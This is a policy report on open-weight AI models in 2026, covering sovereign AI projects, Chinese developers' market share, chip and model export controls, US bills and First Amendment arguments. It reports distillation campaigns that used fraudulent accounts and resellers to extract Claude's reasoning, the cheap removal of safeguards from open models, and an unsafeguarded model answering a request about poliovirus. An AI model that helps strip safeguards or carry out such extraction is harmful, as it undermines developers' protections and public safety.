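Of the 50 projects, 23 used open weights from elsewhere, which is more than half of the 40 that disclosed their method. Some used several base models. Meta's Llama appears 14 times, models from the French company Mistral 7 times, Google's Gemma 6 times, Qwen 5 times and OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper 3 times. The projects also add to the supply of open models, as 43 of them have released their weights in some form or plan to.

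By the end of June, the index had grown to 184 projects in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Governments started 41 projects in the first half of 2026, down from 51 in the previous six months. These figures show almost nothing about the effect of the June order, which came less than three weeks before the data ended. Countries were already concerned about being tied to one vendor before the order. In April, CNAS (2026) wrote that they increasingly saw open weights as the most practical way to avoid this.

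About 40% of the model projects now train from scratch, which CNAS attributes to the fear that foreign providers might cut them off. These models are far from the frontier. Roughly two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, so their weights would fit in 35 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Such models can be good enough for a narrow task. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, which Switzerland trained from scratch, and the fine-tuned model translates confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout.

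For most governments, adapting a foreign open model costs much less than training one, but they still need machines to run it. Infrastructure such as data centres and computing programmes made up 80% of the new projects in the first half of 2026. A country that has the weights but rents all its servers abroad can still lose the service.

### Who gained, and how they earn money

Chinese developers gained most of the new usage. Seven of the ten most-used open-model developers on OpenRouter over the year were Chinese, and together they had 83% of open-weight tokens, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026). DeepSeek had 46% of those tokens but 31% of the spending on open models, because its prices are low.

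American developers have lost ground in everyday use, though not yet in government projects. An August commentary in Fortune (2026) reports that Qwen has passed one billion downloads and replaced Llama as the most downloaded family of open models, and that Llama has fallen below 1% of routed usage. Downloads are a rough measure, since one team may download the same model many times. Nolan notes that recent American releases from Thinking Machines Lab and Meta generally haven't matched Kimi K3's scale or its appeal to developers. Even so, three-fifths of the foreign models that governments build on are American, and Llama is still the most common.

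Mistral is the main European developer of open models. The last new government model announced as Mistral-based in the index's 2025 data was Poland's PLLuM, in February, even though European governments talked a great deal about independence that year. Mistral has instead grown by running cloud services for governments, and it is partnering with Morocco to develop models for Arabic, Darija and Amazigh.

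A developer that gives away a model's weights can still charge people to use the model on its servers. DeepSeek earned 475 million yuan (about $71 million) in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025. Its API business had a gross margin of 82.9%, so the direct costs of providing the service were less than a fifth of what customers paid. After research and other expenses, the company lost 715 million yuan.

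Published weights make this business harder, because another host can offer the same model for less. In August, Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they would earn from services built on Kimi K3. Developers can also keep prices higher by publishing better models. Customers on Vercel paid more than eleven times as much per token for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 as for DeepSeek's models. Google and Amazon are in an easier position than the Chinese startups because they have other large businesses and don't need their open models to pay for themselves.

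### Dependence on Chinese developers

A user who switches from Anthropic to Moonshot may only replace dependence on an American company with dependence on a Chinese one. In July, nearly 200 American startups told President Trump that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would put hundreds of startups out of business (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). They had an interest in making the threat sound serious, but their letter is still good evidence that many young companies have no easy substitute for these models.

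A common argument for open models is that nobody can take back downloaded weights, so a company running Kimi K3 on its own servers could keep using it even if Moonshot closed. Chatham House considers foreign open models significantly better for middle powers than foreign proprietary ones, but warns that they may still create dependence.

This reply applies to fewer users than the market figures suggest. Vercel's monthly shares count only use of models that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai host themselves, and these Chinese companies can cut customers off just as Anthropic did. People who downloaded the Kimi app are in the same position. Both groups would have to switch to another host or get the weights to have the protection that open weights offer.

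A company that runs its own copy of an open model still depends on a developer to release the next version. If the length of task that closed models can handle keeps doubling every 5.5 months, the rate Mozilla estimated, an open model that nobody improved would fall behind by a further factor of about 4.5 in a year (2^(12/5.5)). Alibaba has signalled that it may publish less of Qwen in future. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told AFP that if models at the level of Mythos are risky, "China will also not want them to be open".

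Running a model privately doesn't remove what its developer trained into it. Mengad told AFP that fears about Chinese models were more "psychological, emotional than rational", which is fair about data privacy if the user controls the server. But a company that uses such a model to write code or answer political questions still has to test its output, as it should with an American model.

Users can limit the risk by keeping copies of models from more than one country. According to Raschka's December figures, a buyer who accepted only American weights was nearly three months further behind the closed models than one who also accepted Chinese weights.

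## How controls on chips, model outputs and exports affect open-model developers

People who use open models because they can't access the most capable ones depend on developers who also face controls. American AI companies try to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs, and the US government limits the chips those rivals can buy or rent. Since October 2026, Chinese developers have also had to register some technology exports with their own government. These measures mostly affect Chinese companies, which make most of the strongest open-weight models.

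### Learning from another model's answers

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. A developer that has a stronger model's weights can read these probabilities and train its own model to reproduce them. A developer that uses the stronger model through a hosted service usually gets only the text, so it collects many pairs of a question *x* and an answer *y* and trains its own model, the student, to make those answers more likely. Training lowers the average of −log *q*(*y*|*x*), where *q*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the student gives to the answer. In principle, this average is lowest when the student gives each answer the same probability as the stronger model, the teacher, does. In practice, the student learns mainly how the teacher behaves on the kinds of question the developer asked.

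Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes other uses for a teacher model. A developer can have it write tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, in which the student model makes its own attempts and is rewarded for good ones. The teacher can also grade those attempts. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader, and of asking it to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which gives a student worked examples to learn from.

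On 23 February, six weeks before it announced Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

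That is only about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach, so Anthropic looked for similar prompts arriving from many accounts at once. It traced the accounts to the labs partly through request metadata, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the three laboratories got access through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The sales ban made access harder for these companies but did not prevent it.

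### How much distillation contributes

Anthropic says the Chinese laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on abilities they extracted from American models. It reports no comparison of the same model trained with and without Claude's answers, which would be the best test of this claim. Its post also includes no reply from the three laboratories. Anthropic competes with all of them and supports tighter chip controls, so it has an interest in a high estimate of how much they gained from American models.

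Anthropic's own figures suggest that Claude's answers do not fully explain DeepSeek's popularity. DeepSeek made less than 1% of the exchanges Anthropic identified, yet its models processed 46% of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter over the year. Low prices account for some of that popularity. DeepSeek may also have used other companies' models, or accounts that Anthropic missed. But 150,000 exchanges are a small amount of training data, and they probably contributed much less to DeepSeek's models than the company's own work did.

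Moonshot's models provide better evidence about distillation, but it is mixed. In July, Kimi K3 came close to Claude Fable 5 on general tests but did far worse at writing exploits. Distillation could explain the difference, because Anthropic's filters block the exploit-writing answers that Moonshot would have needed to copy. Moonshot putting less effort into security would explain it equally well. By November, Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5 in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5 only to approved organisations, so Moonshot probably developed much of that skill without copying Mythos 5's answers.

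A group of technology companies has rejected the charge that Kimi was built on stolen material, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. In a letter opposing a ban on open weights, the companies argued that policymakers should not confuse distillation with unlawful misappropriation. Anthropic also considers distillation generally legitimate and notes that developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but it objects to competitors using false accounts to break its terms.

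### What open developers lose when the best model is hidden

When a developer withholds its best model, open developers cannot use it to generate answers, tasks and grades for training, or compare their own models with it. For most of them, this loss was brief in 2026, because OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fable 5 came out in June with filters that reroute some distillation requests. If an older model answers a rerouted request, the open developer can learn only from that older model.

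The controls also burden developers who never broke the rules. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. A university group that wants to compare its own open model with Claude may now face stricter checks before it gets an account.

Open-model developers can learn from each other's models instead of hosted ones. Downloaded weights let them see the probability a model gives to every possible next token, which makes an open model a more informative teacher than an equally good hosted one, and no provider can cut off their access. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* says that Western startups and researchers already use each new Qwen, Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek model as a teacher and a source of synthetic training data. Restrictions on Chinese releases would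 therefore also set back open developers in the West.

### Whom the November chip rule binds

The US rule that took effect on 19 November targets Chinese developers who rent US chips in other countries. CNAS (2026) lists this practice, chip smuggling and distillation as ways these developers build their models. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for companies based in countries of concern to train advanced models on US chips.

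A supplier needs a licence to export chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies from the countries the rule covers. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese, because the rule classifies companies by where their ultimate parent is based. Morrison Foerster says the rule also covers later changes of use. An operator that bought chips for local customers may therefore need a licence to rent them to a Chinese developer, even if it took no part in the original export.

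"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, either at one site or across linked sites that work as one. A chip's total processing performance is roughly the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance is about 15,800, and the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

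### What a developer can do below the threshold

A common approximation puts the operations needed for training at six times the number of parameters a model uses per token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. A developer who rented 760 H100s and ran them at 40% of their maximum speed would get about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. The second and third rows below assume a model that uses 55 billion parameters per token, as Amazon's Ergo does.

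| Training job | Operations | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| A model at the 10²⁶ threshold in China's draft export controls | 10²⁶ | 10.5 years |
| A 55-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens | 10²⁵ | About 1 year |
| The same model on 26 billion tokens of a teacher's answers | 9 × 10²¹ | About 8 hours |

The last row corresponds to MiniMax's 13 million exchanges if each had 2,000 tokens. Even if the exchanges were ten times as long, training on them would take only a few days. The chip rule can therefore slow a developer training a large model from scratch, but it does little to stop one from training an existing model on another model's answers.

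Anthropic argues that distillation on a large scale requires advanced chips, so chip controls limit it as well as direct training. This argument is more convincing for reinforcement learning, where the student model has to make many attempts at each task, than for plain imitation of a teacher model's answers, which needs little computing. Chip controls may even increase the incentive to distil, since imitation saves some of the computing a developer would otherwise need.

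Staying below the threshold is easier when serving a finished model. Kimi K3's published weights fill 20 H100s, so at 24 per copy, 760 H100s could run about thirty copies. Moonshot would need more copies than that to run a large international business, and the rule counts computing for customers the same as computing for training.

Publishing the weights gives Moonshot another way to reach those customers. A Brazilian or American hosting company can download the weights and run the model on its own chips. The host would be providing computing to its own customers, which the rule does not appear to cover. It is less clear whether the rule covers a host that shares its revenue with Moonshot, an arrangement Microsoft, Amazon and Google were discussing in August, because the rule applies to computing provided "to or for" a Chinese company.

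The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes China's support for open weights as partly a hedge against US limits on computing power. *Two Loops*, by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, finds that US chip controls mainly restrict the training of frontier models and are poorly suited to limiting their use in factories and robots. The controls may therefore give Chinese developers another reason to publish weights, since foreign hosts can supply the chips. The controls also reduce the developers' income from hosting, which pays for training the next model.

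### How much the rule could slow training

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates the United States' advantage over Chinese companies in total computing power. With strict enforcement, the advantage in 2027 would be twelvefold instead of sixfold. By 2030 it would be fivefold to seventeenfold, depending mostly on how many chips China makes itself. If the United States instead let Chinese companies rent computing power from large American cloud providers, the advantage would fall to threefold to fivefold by 2030.

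These estimates cover all Chinese companies, not just open-model developers. The strict scenario also assumes that the United States stops chip smuggling and withdraws licences for Nvidia's H200 chip, so the November rule would cause only part of the change. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled course between the two scenarios. It cites reports that the Commerce Department had paused its investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying US computing to Chinese customers. The department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its restricted list on 23 November.

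Data centres that already provided this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they risk restrictions on future chip purchases. Morrison Foerster considers some of the Commerce Department's claims about the legal status of these older arrangements open to challenge. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January, so the threshold may still change.

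The rule also affects developers with no connection to China. Chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. Suppliers don't need a licence if the buyer or user is a qualifying company based in the United States. A Brazilian university that wants to train an open model may therefore find it quicker to rent from an American cloud company than to buy its own machines.

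### Three tests in China's draft

According to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), Reuters reported on 8 July that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The strictest option was to bar public release. Nine days later, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source. The draft export controls of 16 October are a compromise between these positions and are much milder than a ban.

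Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, published the fullest explanation of the draft, which 上游新闻's *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) reprinted. It gives three measures of a model that the government may restrict:

- training that took more than 10²⁶ operations
- more than 2 trillion parameters
- ability that ranks among the ten best in the world.

Meeting any one of them is apparently enough, since Chan's news report on the draft presented size and ability as alternatives.

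The tests cover different models. By the approximation above, a model that uses 55 billion parameters per token would need to train on about 300 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. Large models that use only a small share of their parameters at a time could therefore pass the 2 trillion mark long before the training threshold. Both thresholds are fixed, so more models will meet them as developers build larger ones.

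The third test depends on a model's rank, which can fall as competitors release better models. A Chinese model that is eighth in the world in March may be fifteenth by June. If it is also small enough to escape the other tests, its developer could then export it freely, so the control would only delay the export. The explanation does not specify which ranking to use, and the choice matters because Kimi K3 ranked much higher in July on general tests than on tests of writing exploits.

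The draft would control some models regardless of their size. It would ban the export of models trained on what China classes as core data and restrict those trained on "important" data. It would also ban advanced agent technology built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, well over the limit. It also meets the ability test, since in July it ranked behind only Claude Fable 5 and two configurations of GPT-5.6, according to the Atlantic Council. The draft would still not restrict it, because Moonshot published the weights on 27 July and the draft exempts technology that is already public, so foreign companies can keep copying and running it.

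Moonshot could still sell foreigners access to a successor from its own servers without a licence. It would need permission to install the model on servers abroad before publishing the weights. Publishing the weights would also count as an export, but open-source releases would get an automatic licence, which 上游新闻 describes as allowing export almost as soon as the developer files. Chinese companies would get the same quick treatment for data centres that they build and run abroad, though the American rule makes those harder to equip.

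Temporary rules already require developers to register before exporting. By 22 October, six days after the draft appeared, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone on to release models openly and license them abroad. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that DeepSeek's models were already in use around the world, so registration was not its first permission to operate abroad. The temporary rules also did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was close to the best closed models, on 4 November.

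At the start of December the list was still a draft. Automatic licensing would require little more than some paperwork from open developers, but they would have to notify the government before they publish. If the Chinese government later dropped automatic licensing, it could hold back a particular model without passing a new law. According to Yuyuan Tantian, companies now mainly want to know whether clearer guidance on applying the rules will follow.

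What the account says is consistent with events so far, although its link to the state broadcaster gives it reason to reassure foreign customers. Webster notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that observers have predicted a forced move to closed models since January 2025, while open releases have continued. Catherine Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), reads the draft as a sign that Beijing can shut off the supply of open models, although it is not doing so now.

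### Countries that build on Chinese weights

The American export order in June made Chinese open models look like the safer choice. Two weeks later, Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quoted the policy expert Saif Khan, who expected much of the world to prefer them to American frontier models, at least on the margin. The October draft weakens the case for choosing Chinese models. In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri sees the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open weights, with implications for governments that want AI under their own control.

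The risk to a country depends on what it has built. Few government language models are based on Qwen, and most national models are small. A Chinese base model with 70 billion parameters is far below the 2 trillion limit and would rarely rank among the world's ten best, so governments could probably keep getting new versions even under a strict reading of the draft.

Private companies and research groups are more exposed. Chinese models' share of AI workloads worldwide rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% at the end of 2025, according to CNAS (2026). Startups that sell coding agents or legal research tools often want the strongest open model available, the kind the draft covers. Thorbecke argues that a real cut-off could hurt foreign startups and research institutions even more than the Chinese AI industry.

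An article in Lawfare compares China's open models to the subsidised telephone equipment that Chinese companies sold abroad twenty years ago. Ethiopia came to depend on its telephone network, and it needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain bargaining power. The comparison fits a country that also buys Chinese data centres and cloud services, but it fits less well where a country has only downloaded a model, because it can run a different one on the same servers. Users would have to repeat their fine-tuning and testing, which is expensive but much easier than replacing a telephone network.

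Some governments may decide to train their own models. consensusdrift lists Japan, India, Germany and South Korea as working on models meant to reach the frontier, and notes that any they publish would add to the models available to everyone else. Training a model would be harder for countries on the new American licensing list. If Brazil or Indonesia wanted to train a large model because it no longer trusted the supply from China, it would need the US government's permission to import the chips, or would have to rent them from an American company.

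## Whether published weights can be restricted

Withholding a hosted model limits access to its abilities only until someone publishes an equally good open model. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by September its own researchers judged that an open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, could build exploits at a comparable level. A Lawfare article calls it a fallacy that the United States can stay ahead by denying its best models to rivals. Officials who want to limit dangerous abilities therefore have to deal with open models too. After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, some officials began to discuss restricting Chinese open models.

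### What a developer gives up by publishing

Moonshot cannot switch off Kimi K3 the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5, or monitor the copies that people run themselves. If it found a dangerous fault in the model, it could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone install it.

Users can also remove the safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says removing them from Z.ai's newest open model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a test by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI. Yoon asked a Chinese open model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and received instructions. The test shows that the model no longer refused such requests, but it does not show that the instructions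 would have worked.

There is some evidence of real harm. The House committees cite public reports that an attacker used an open-source tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks in autumn 2026. The attacker may not have needed an open model, since hackers have misused hosted ones too. But a company hosting a model can close an attacker's account and study the logs.

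### The argument after Kimi K3

Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a lower price, and several officials responded within days. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that detailed American standards did not yet exist. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using distillation to train K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

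The Commerce Department's Entity List mainly restricts what Americans may send to a company, so on its own it does little to stop them from downloading models the company gives away. Z.ai is already on the list, yet American developers quickly adopted its GLM-5.2 model in June. SiliconANGLE says an older proposal to add Chinese developers to the list would in effect have barred US companies from using their models without a licence, but Z.ai's experience suggests otherwise.

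On 24 July a group of companies led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts on its website. More than 200 companies and organisations signed it. They concede that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argue that outsiders can find faults in an open model that they would miss in a closed one. They ask the government to help startups and researchers get computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

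Many of the letter's signatories have a commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, so it gains when more companies run their own. The security firms Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had early access to Mythos Preview and still signed, which suggests that exclusion was not their reason for signing. OpenAI signed too, days after Axios reported that the company was warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open models. The two positions are compatible, because OpenAI wanted a national framework for evaluating models and the letter opposes prohibition.

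Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a post Anthropic published on 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are rarely legitimate American businesses, or a Chinese military that trains its own model in secret. He instead wanted the government to keep chips from China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

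Amodei and the signatories therefore agree that a blanket ban is a bad idea, but disagree about what the government should assume before it tests a model. Amodei objects to the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

### Bills in Congress

The US government had not banned Chinese open models from the commercial market by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Congress has worked on narrower measures. In September it advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that month to let the government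 block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

By December, there were three more bills that would have given the government power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| Proposal | Latest reported stage | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| China FIREWALL Act | Introduced 1 October | Stop federal agencies from using or buying Chinese models, or software built on them |
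| Section 1651 of the Senate defence bill | Proposal in mid-October | Stop the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese companies, among others, and models derived from them |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced by early December | Require approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised text in early December | Have independent organisations test models, without binding federal safety standards |
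| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in early December | Put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release |

The House committees' report of 20 November is the most alarmed official account of Chinese open models. The committees examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, use these models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory as uses. The committees compare the models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace. Even so, none of the report's five groups of recommendations has a heading that proposes a ban. The recommendations include building an American alternative, finding out which models companies are running,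 and penalising illicit distillation.

### Stopping a model before its developer publishes it

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A government could keep a model from everyone only before publication, because a single company still holds the weights then.

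The voluntary federal reviews reportedly exclude open models. The MONITOR and SAFE bills would probably cover open models from American developers, since publishing weights is a way of releasing a model. But most of the SAFE bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is longer than open developers might need to catch up with today's closed models. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model much sooner.

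None of this would stop Moonshot or Z.ai from publishing in China. MacCarthy suggests making compliance with American safety rules a condition of access to the American market. That would give Chinese developers that earn money from American customers a reason to submit their models for testing, but it would matter less to those that publish their weights to gain users elsewhere. Amodei and MacCarthy conclude that controls would need China's cooperation. Amodei thinks cooperation is possible on biological weapons, because China also has an interest in preventing them.

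Developers that host their models can also make it harder for others to copy the models' abilities. In October, Anthropic introduced defences against distillation, including a limit on editing past conversations, because such edits had helped copiers extract Claude's reasoning. According to Zhou, Anthropic says the measures cut the amount of reasoning outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 percent. David Sacks, the White House adviser, suggested that such defences could reduce the need for government intervention. The defences would help less against a developer that no longer relies on Claude, and Anthropic warned that copiers would move to less protected services.

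### Download sites and cloud hosts

Most people get open weights from a public site such as Hugging Face, and those who lack the hardware run them on a cloud company's servers. MacCarthy argues that a US ban could apply to both the sites and the cloud companies. It might not remove every copy, but it would make a banned model as unattractive to ordinary companies as other illegal goods.

A site can easily take down exact copies of banned weights by computing a short fingerprint of each file and comparing it with a list of banned ones. But fine-tuning the weights or storing them with fewer bits changes the file's fingerprint. Users have built more than 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. A site would have to examine such models one by one or trust whoever uploaded them. People could also get the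 original weights from a Chinese site or a file-sharing network.

Cloud companies have more control over very large models such as Kimi K3, because few small groups own the hardware to run them. A company that offers K3 as a hosted service could withdraw it in minutes. A company that only rents out servers would have to inspect its customers' files to know what they were running, and many customers would object. GLM-5.3 needs much less hardware, which an attacker could buy or rent in another country.

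A ban at these two points would therefore mostly stop people who obey the law or don't want much trouble, including some criminals. MacCarthy is right that a law can be useful without perfect enforcement. But his comparison with gun control only partly fits, because guns are hard to copy and model weights are files. Copyright infringement, another of his examples, also involves files, and it remains common.

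### Government purchasing and chips

A government can choose what it buys without finding every copy of a model. The China FIREWALL Act would make federal agencies remove affected applications from their systems, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. It would also stop American companies from selling the government software built on Chinese models. Zhou suggests that firms serving federal agencies may therefore rely less on those models.

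This approach addresses the House committees' worry about dependence but does little about attackers, who don't sell to the government. It also requires proof of where a model came from, because Section 1651 covers models "substantially derived" from banned ones, including through distillation. An expert can usually recognise a fine-tuned copy by its close resemblance to the original, but a distilled model has its own weights, so an inspector would need training records or would have to infer its origin from its behaviour.

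Chip controls work earlier, before a model is trained. Amodei calls them the most direct way to keep China from overtaking the United States, and says they also help indirectly against misuse by making it harder to train powerful models outside the reach of US law. They can't do much about weights already in circulation, because an attacker needs only a few chips to run a frontier model that may have taken many thousands to train.

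### The exception for published software

The exception for published software in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) protects open weights better than hosted models, because anyone can download the weights and pass them on. *The open weight paradox* explains that the Biden administration's January 2025 rule followed this principle and controlled only the weights of closed models.

Whether the exception applies depends on what the licence allows. Moonshot's requirement that large companies display the name of its K2 model does not stop anyone from sharing the weights. A licence that banned sharing them might put a model outside the exception.

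The law is less clear about the moment of publication. The Commerce Department could send a developer an "is informed" letter beforehand and argue that uploading the weights publicly is an export. The developer would reply that the upload publishes the weights, which takes them out of the EAR. Commerce could try to settle the matter by writing a rule that keeps published AI weights under the EAR, as it did long ago for certain encryption software. A developer would then probably challenge the rule on free speech grounds under the First Amendment.

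### Are weights speech?

If weights count as speech, a licence requirement would be a prior restraint, meaning a rule that blocks expression before it happens. American courts are especially suspicious of such rules. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights don't generally qualify as speech because they function mainly as instructions for a machine, unlike source code, which people use to express ideas to each other.

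Another article in Lawfare disagrees, arguing that language models are models of human expression and so have a claim to the same protection as "pure speech". A restriction would then have to pass strict scrutiny, so the government would need to show that it serves a compelling purpose and goes no further than necessary. A ban on one model that had failed a test for biological weapons might survive this, but a ban on every Chinese open model, including weak ones, would be much harder to defend.

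Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. It argues that a model's outputs are poorly described as one person's message to another, because a model can express opinions that neither its developer nor its user holds, but it accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, yet they would still class a restriction on open release as a prior restraint. A developer who lost the argument about weights might therefore still have a case.

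Whether model weights are speech is unsettled, so Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. The encryption cases of the 1990s suggest what those protections would be.

### The encryption cases

In the early 1990s the United States controlled strong encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued after the State Department said he needed a licence to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him, two to one. The judges held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion. The rules set no firm deadline for a decision and did not provide for prompt review by a court. Lutnick's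 "is informed" letter of June 2026, which applied until further notice and gave no reasons, would be open to similar objections.

Other courts allowed the government more control over code. In 1996 a judge in Washington upheld a restriction on exporting a disk of source code, although the State Department had allowed the export of a book containing the same code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech, but said that regulations aimed at what the code does need only pass a less demanding test.

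None of these cases settled the question. The court withdrew the Bernstein ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Corgea's *The crypto wars are back* treats the collapse of the encryption controls as a warning about the controls on AI models. Its best point is that the people who obeyed the rules were the ones who least needed to be stopped. This also applies to published weights, since attackers can ignore a ban on downloading them.

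The comparison also fails because the Bernstein ruling covered source code, which people can read, and expressly left aside object code, which only machines use. Kimi K3's weights would fill 2.8 billion pages at a thousand numbers to a page, and nobody could learn an idea by reading them. Researchers do study weights to understand how models work, but this is more like examining a specimen than reading a colleague's argument.

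Encryption is also mostly defensive. Its spread protected bank customers and made eavesdropping harder, though it also helped some criminals hide. A model that writes exploits helps attackers as well as defenders. Finally, a good programmer anywhere could write an encryption program from a published description, so American controls had little chance of keeping it from foreigners. Because only a few companies can train a frontier model, a government that acts before they publish the weights has a better chance of success than the United States had with encryption.

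### What a ban would prevent and what it would cost

The case for restricting open weights rests on the fact that publication cannot be undone. A government that allows a release and later finds that the model helps people make a pandemic virus has no remedy, whereas one that holds back a harmless model by mistake can allow its release a few months later. This is a good reason for caution about the most capable models, but not for restricting models whose abilities are already freely available elsewhere, because holding those back would protect nobody.

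How much caution makes sense also depends on how fast defenders can respond. A company can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and defenders can use the same open model to find it first. They have no such advantage in biology, where Amodei fears that a capable model could let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. The signatories' comparison with open-source software, where more people looking at the code means more repairs, fits software flaws much better than biological weapons.

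A ban would hurt people who follow the law most. A small security firm, for example, would lose a tool that its attackers could keep using. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", since researchers can modify and study open models more freely than closed ones. An article in Just Security warns that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse inside the United States.

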